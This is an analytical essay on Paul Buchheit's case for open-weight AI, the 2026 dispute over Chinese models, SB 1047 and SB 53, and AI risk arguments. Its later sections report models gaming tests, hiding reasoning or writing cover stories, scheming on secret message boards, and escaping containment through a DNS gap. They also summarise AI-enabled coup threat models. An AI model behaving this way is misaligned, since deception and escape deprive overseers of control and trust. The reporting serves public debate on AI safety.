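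One of his answers was that the law should at least protect people's right to build AI. He pointed out that startups are designing hardware that might be orders of magnitude more efficient, and he was willing to bet that the basic learning algorithms would be far better within ten years. He also wanted a coalition of people who favor open source, so that everyone wasn't relying "on Facebook saving us". He knew that Meta was partly opportunistic, since it was behind its competitors and free models would weaken them. He saw nothing wrong with that, because a company is more likely to keep doing what is good for it.

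A right to build AI does little for someone who can't afford the computers. Making training cheaper helps more, but it also helps the largest companies. If better methods cut the cost of training a given model from $1 billion to $10 million, many more groups could afford to train it, but a company with $1 billion could use the same methods to train a much better one. The lower cost wouldn't necessarily close the gap between them.

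Developers can also save money by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Buchheit didn't mention distillation, but the signatories of the 2026 letter defend it as a legitimate technique. It lets a smaller laboratory benefit from a leading laboratory's spending, but if open models depend heavily on it, someone else still has to pay to develop frontier models.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, raised a related objection in July 2026. He argued that open-weight models discourage companies from investing in AI and will eventually leave the state to provide AI, a future he called "full AI communism". Dellinger (2026) pointed out in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that free models also threaten OpenAI's profits. The problem Ball describes is still real, because a company that gives away its model has to recover the cost of training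 somewhere else.

### Who releases open weights now

Buchheit was right not to rely on Meta. Llama 4 disappointed users, and the company reportedly planned to move to closed models, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. Meta later said it would release open versions of its next generation of models. By August 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, was proprietary, although Meta was still campaigning in Washington for open models.

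Other Western companies release open-weight models, including Mistral in France and Nvidia, with its Nemotron models. The wider coalition Buchheit wanted has at least begun to form.

Most of the best open models now come from China. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counts at least five Chinese labs whose releases match or beat the best American one. According to a16z, Andreessen's investment firm, open Chinese models made up as much as 30 percent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, so it probably overstates these models' share among ordinary users.

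The gap between open and closed models has narrowed, widened and narrowed again. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compared the two groups' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023. The best open models kept pace for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 pulled ahead. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which nearly caught up. Ball judged it about as good at programming as the best public models from the first quarter of the year, which would put it a few months behind.

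This conflicts with Buchheit's claim on Lightcone that freedom is why America is ahead and that "you can't build a model in that environment", because a Chinese model has to lie about Tiananmen Square. Chinese companies evidently can build one. A model that evades questions about 1989 can still write excellent software, since the censored subjects have little to do with most of what people use it for. American companies still have the best closed models, but they also have better access to advanced chips, so their lead doesn't show that censorship held China back.

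China's lead in open models also undermines the litmus test, because by that test China would look freer than the United States. Open weights let people copy and change a model, but they are little evidence that the country that produced it allows free speech.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models. The Trump administration had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist, and officials now promised to investigate whether Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Ball suggested the government wouldn't need a ban, because it could scare regulated businesses away by warning of possible backdoors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

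Y Combinator's leaders joined more than 200 startups and investors in the new Little Tech Alliance, which wrote to the administration to oppose any ban on Chinese models. Y Combinator was also among the first 25 signatories of the open letter of July 24, with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. The letter makes many of the arguments Buchheit does, though he is not named on it because it lists organizations rather than people. The signatories warn against concentrating AI "behind a small number of closed models" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open ones.

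*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon and OpenAI. Google and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also signed, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks.

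Many signatories would profit from cheap models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* explains the letter as a standard business strategy, since a company gains when the things its customers need alongside its product become cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Y Combinator invests in startups that would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic. The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Buchheit liked open source long before he invested in AI startups, so his investments don't explain his view. But most of the coalition he asked for supports open models, as Meta did, because they are good for business, and its members may withdraw their support when that is no longer true.

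The dispute also showed a limit to his claim that open source is uncontrollable. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which would take more than 40 high-end gaming graphics cards. Almost everyone who uses it will therefore rent it from a company that runs it on large servers. Trump reportedly considered an executive order that would hold American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. Such an order would make the model much harder for most people to use, even though they could still download the weights freely.

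## AI risk, its advocates and regulation

Buchheit opposes most regulation of AI, but he doesn't think the technology is safe. He told Lightcone that the worst case is "permanent lockdown", in which AI creates a totalitarian system "from which escape is impossible" because it censors even people's thoughts. Humans would end up as zoo animals. He thinks this could happen if an authoritarian government such as China's got the most powerful AI first, or if free countries accepted central control in the name of safety.

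He doesn't explain why such a system would last forever when past dictatorships did not, but AI safety researchers have offered an answer. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can leak or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of both. They worry most about AI that is loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the best models. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had earlier argued that AI could keep a regime's goals fixed for a very long time. Rulers eventually die, but software doesn't age, and its operators can keep many copies and check them against one another for changes.

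Buchheit shares his greatest fear with some of the people he calls doomers, and they agree with him that no one should have sole access to the best models. They disagree about safeguards. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, but a would-be dictator could train that refusal out of an open model.

### Loss of control

Many safety researchers also fear that AI will escape human control even without a dictator. Buchheit says very little about this. He came closest when he blamed secrecy for the danger, telling Lightcone that doomers want AI built in a secret government laboratory and that this is "how you get Skynet", the rogue military AI of the *Terminator* films.

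The usual argument for this risk applies no matter who owns the AI or how many people run it. Developers want a model to do its tasks honestly, but they can reward only what their tests measure, so a model that cheats without getting caught does as well as an honest one or better. As models become more capable, they find more ways to cheat and get better at noticing when someone is watching. Researchers have long relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer to catch cheating. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story.

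Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend and recently joined its board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he estimated a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also said that no single current method is more likely than not to let people control one. These numbers are one expert's judgment, and others in the field would give much lower ones.

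The newsletter Platformer raised this objection against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had argued much as Buchheit does. Zuckerberg wrote that "people and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance each other", and concluded that the best course is to give everyone superintelligence. Platformer objected that this turns safety into a question of who has power, when developers are already having trouble controlling their models. It cited OpenAI models that had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. No published reply to Buchheit seems to make the objection, but it applies equally to him, because people can use AI to check one another only if the AI does what they ask.

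### The argument from failed predictions

Buchheit's main reply to doomers is that people like them have been wrong before. He was the fourth of five children, born in the 1970s, and he says strangers in shops gave his mother nasty looks because they thought large families were killing the planet. He blames *The Population Bomb*, which convinced people that mass famine was coming, and also mentions *The Limits to Growth*. He sees a continual string of such predictions from people who always want central control. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) similarly likens Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

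Buchheit is right about Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They didn't, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. Ehrlich also favored coercion, and wrote that the United States should have backed a proposal to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children. But *The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a poor example. Its computer model projected a collapse during the twenty-first century if growth continued unchanged, so the absence of famine in the 1980s could not refute it.

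But Ehrlich's mistake about food is weak evidence about neural networks, and other warnings have come true. Scientists warned of a pandemic for years before Covid, which Buchheit himself says killed tens of millions of people. Nobody would be left to point to a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of such predictions would contain only failures however high the risk was. Buchheit's own warning of a totalitarian system that no one can ever escape is also a prediction of doom, so if the record of failed prophecies is a reason to ignore Yudkowsky, it is a reason to ignore him too.

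People who warn of disaster do not always oppose growth. Norman Borlaug, who bred much of the new wheat, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that its success would be temporary unless population growth slowed. People who warn about AI are often building it themselves. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes in *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei appears to put the chance of something going very badly wrong at 10 to 25 percent, and that Amodei, Altman and Musk all say they want to pace the development of frontier models. Buchheit's description of doomers as "degrowth" is hard to apply to these men. His complaint about control is stronger, since rules on the pace of development could benefit the companies already in the lead.

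Buchheit would have a stronger argument if he cited the coercive measures governments took to prevent feared famines. India's government carried out about eight million sterilizations in a single year in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure, and China later limited most couples to one child. The famines Ehrlich predicted never came. This history doesn't show that AI is safe, but people who want emergency powers should explain how a government would give them up if the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought.

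Some proposals meet that test fairly well. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Zvi Mowshowitz imagined people in 2020 being offered a much lower risk of catastrophe if everyone used models three months behind the frontier. He thinks almost anyone should accept, because they would get the same future three months later. Buchheit could still object that whoever enforced the delay might extend it beyond three months.

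### Liability and SB 1047

When Altman asked him about regulation in 2015, Buchheit said it "only makes things worse". He had little confidence that elected representatives would be wise or think far ahead, and he thought that the people who built AI could influence where it went. He also argues against central planning more broadly, on the grounds that no one is smart enough to design the future in detail, so the best anyone can do is give people good tools and let them make their own decisions.

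In the August 2024 interview, Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive and one of the hosts, opened the discussion of SB 1047. He said the bill would impose "personal liability or even criminal liability" on model builders for what their models did, which he compared to jailing a car's designer because a drunk driver hit someone. Buchheit called this "incredibly insidious". He said no one would want to touch a technology with unlimited liability, and anyone who did would put "draconian guardrails" on it.

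The economics behind this are sound. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give its users another $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm. Society would be $9 billion better off with the model, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion by releasing it, and so wouldn't. The problem is worse for open models, whose developers can't charge each user a little more to cover the risk. But with no liability, the developer would release the model even if it caused $20 billion in harm.

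Tan's description of the bill was misleading. SB 1047 would not have sent an engineer to jail for what someone else did with a model. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers, in practice large companies, had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The plan had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, but in a civil case. Carmakers already pay damages in civil cases when a careless design hurts people. The bill's criminal penalty was for lying, because when the episode came out it still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

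Buchheit was closer to the truth about unlimited liability. The bill capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations, but like ordinary negligence law, it put no cap on damages.

Lawmakers softened the bill within a week or so of the episode. They removed the perjury clause, dropped a planned new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" that a model was safe instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would become responsible for the new version. Below that amount, the original developer would still have to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so this rule would have affected open-weight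 models most. Buchheit didn't mention how the bill treated modified copies, though that would have been a better argument than the one about jail.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Unlike Buchheit, Newsom objected that rules only for the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

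A year later to the day, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and summarize the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and the law creates no new liability for harm a model causes. Buchheit had said that liability was a way for regulators to "exert essentially total control". SB 53 gives them far less control than that. It also gives the state some information about what companies are building in secret, which Buchheit ought to welcome.

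Mowshowitz wants AI developers to face more liability. If an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, he would hold its developer strictly liable, perhaps even criminally. That is close to what Tan wrongly said SB 1047 would do. Mowshowitz agrees with Buchheit that governments are bad at choosing technical methods and slow to undo their mistakes, so he prefers liability, which leaves the choice of method to the developer.

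### Competition without anyone in charge

Mowshowitz also gives the main objection to spreading AI widely, which holds even if every AI does what its owner wants. He was discussing the general argument, not Buchheit.

Suppose two companies sell the same service. At one, a manager approves every important decision. The other lets its AI decide, so it works faster and charges less. Customers move to the second company, and the first must dismiss its manager or close. Armies and governments face the same pressure from their rivals. Eventually people still own the AIs but decide almost nothing, even though no one had to seize power or make an obviously foolish choice. For this reason Mowshowitz says that even with a 95 percent chance of making AI do what people intend, the chance of doom is at least 5 percent and could be higher.

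Buchheit hopes AI will make everyone far more intelligent. That would help people stand up to a government or a large company, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to let the AI decide, and might increase it because their rivals would be more capable too. Voters could reserve some decisions for humans by law. Enforcing that law would take the kind of control Buchheit distrusts, because a government would have to apply it to everyone, including people running open models at home, and would need other countries to do the same.

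Concentrating AI would make these rules easier to enforce, but Mowshowitz admits that it would also leave a few people deciding for everyone else. "None of these decisions are good. All of them sound terrifying", he said. He thinks people tend to choose between the dangers of concentrated power and superintelligence according to which one they understand. In his view, those with a visceral fear of concentrated power reject it and hope that superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to its dangers. This describes Buchheit well, except that he expects very powerful AI.

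### Building AI to steer it

Buchheit says ChatGPT forced Google to launch its AI. If so, OpenAI started a race as well as steering a technology that was coming anyway, which complicates the idea that people who build AI can steer it. Buchheit considers this a success, but someone more worried about losing control of AI would see the lost time as a harm.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment. On September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed, and the company again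 stopped training its most capable models.

Buchheit was right that builders have influence that outsiders lack, because OpenAI could halt its own training without waiting for a law. But it stopped only after its containment had failed. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that stops alone may lose ground to companies that don't, and with it some of its influence over how AI develops.

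These escapes also partly support his warning about secret laboratories, because they involved unreleased models that the public knew little about. But the laboratories belonged to companies, not governments. Mowshowitz said that in the earlier incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, no one looked at the test environment for a week. More outside scrutiny might have caught this. Releasing the weights would have been a poor remedy, because it would have put a model that its own developer couldn't contain on thousands of other computers.

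On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it doesn't show how common this view is. Some of the sources think the problem is fixable. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when that is costly.

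Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. These people learned about the danger by building AI, but they had no power to decide what to do about it. Even OpenAI's board, which formally had that power, fired Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out. When Buchheit says that builders gain influence, he seems to mean the few who control the company.

Some insiders now want frontier models to stay inside the leading companies, with outsiders getting only limited products built on them. Buchheit warned that fear of AI would lead to centralization, and these proposals show that it has begun to. But these insiders have seen the models misbehave in tests, so he can't easily dismiss their proposals as more of the usual predictions of doom. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea too, because it would widen the gap between what companies use and what the public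 can see. He would instead limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Buchheit would have little reason to object to this measure, since he said that anything that can predict the next word can predict anything.

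Buchheit would probably object to the rest. Eleven years after he advised Altman to build AI instead of regulating it, Altman has built it and is asking for common rules, because Altman thinks cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Altman and Brockman still share many of Buchheit's values. They write about preserving "individual agency" and "freedom", and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limits may have little effect without an enforcer, but one strong enough to stop any laboratory in the world would have much of the central power that Buchheit fears.

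On the same day, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) took a position in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* that fits Buchheit's fears better than Buchheit's own jokes about Skynet do. New models had begun to outperform Hotz at some kinds of programming, which made him take AI safety more seriously. He would support a pause if it could happen by magic, but he expects a real one to centralize power, and he would rather take his chances with nature than with tyrants. Whether that choice is sensible depends mostly on the odds, and Hotz thinks it unlikely that anyone will gain enough of an advantage to try to wipe everyone else out. Someone who accepted Christiano's estimate of one in three would have much more reason to risk the pause.
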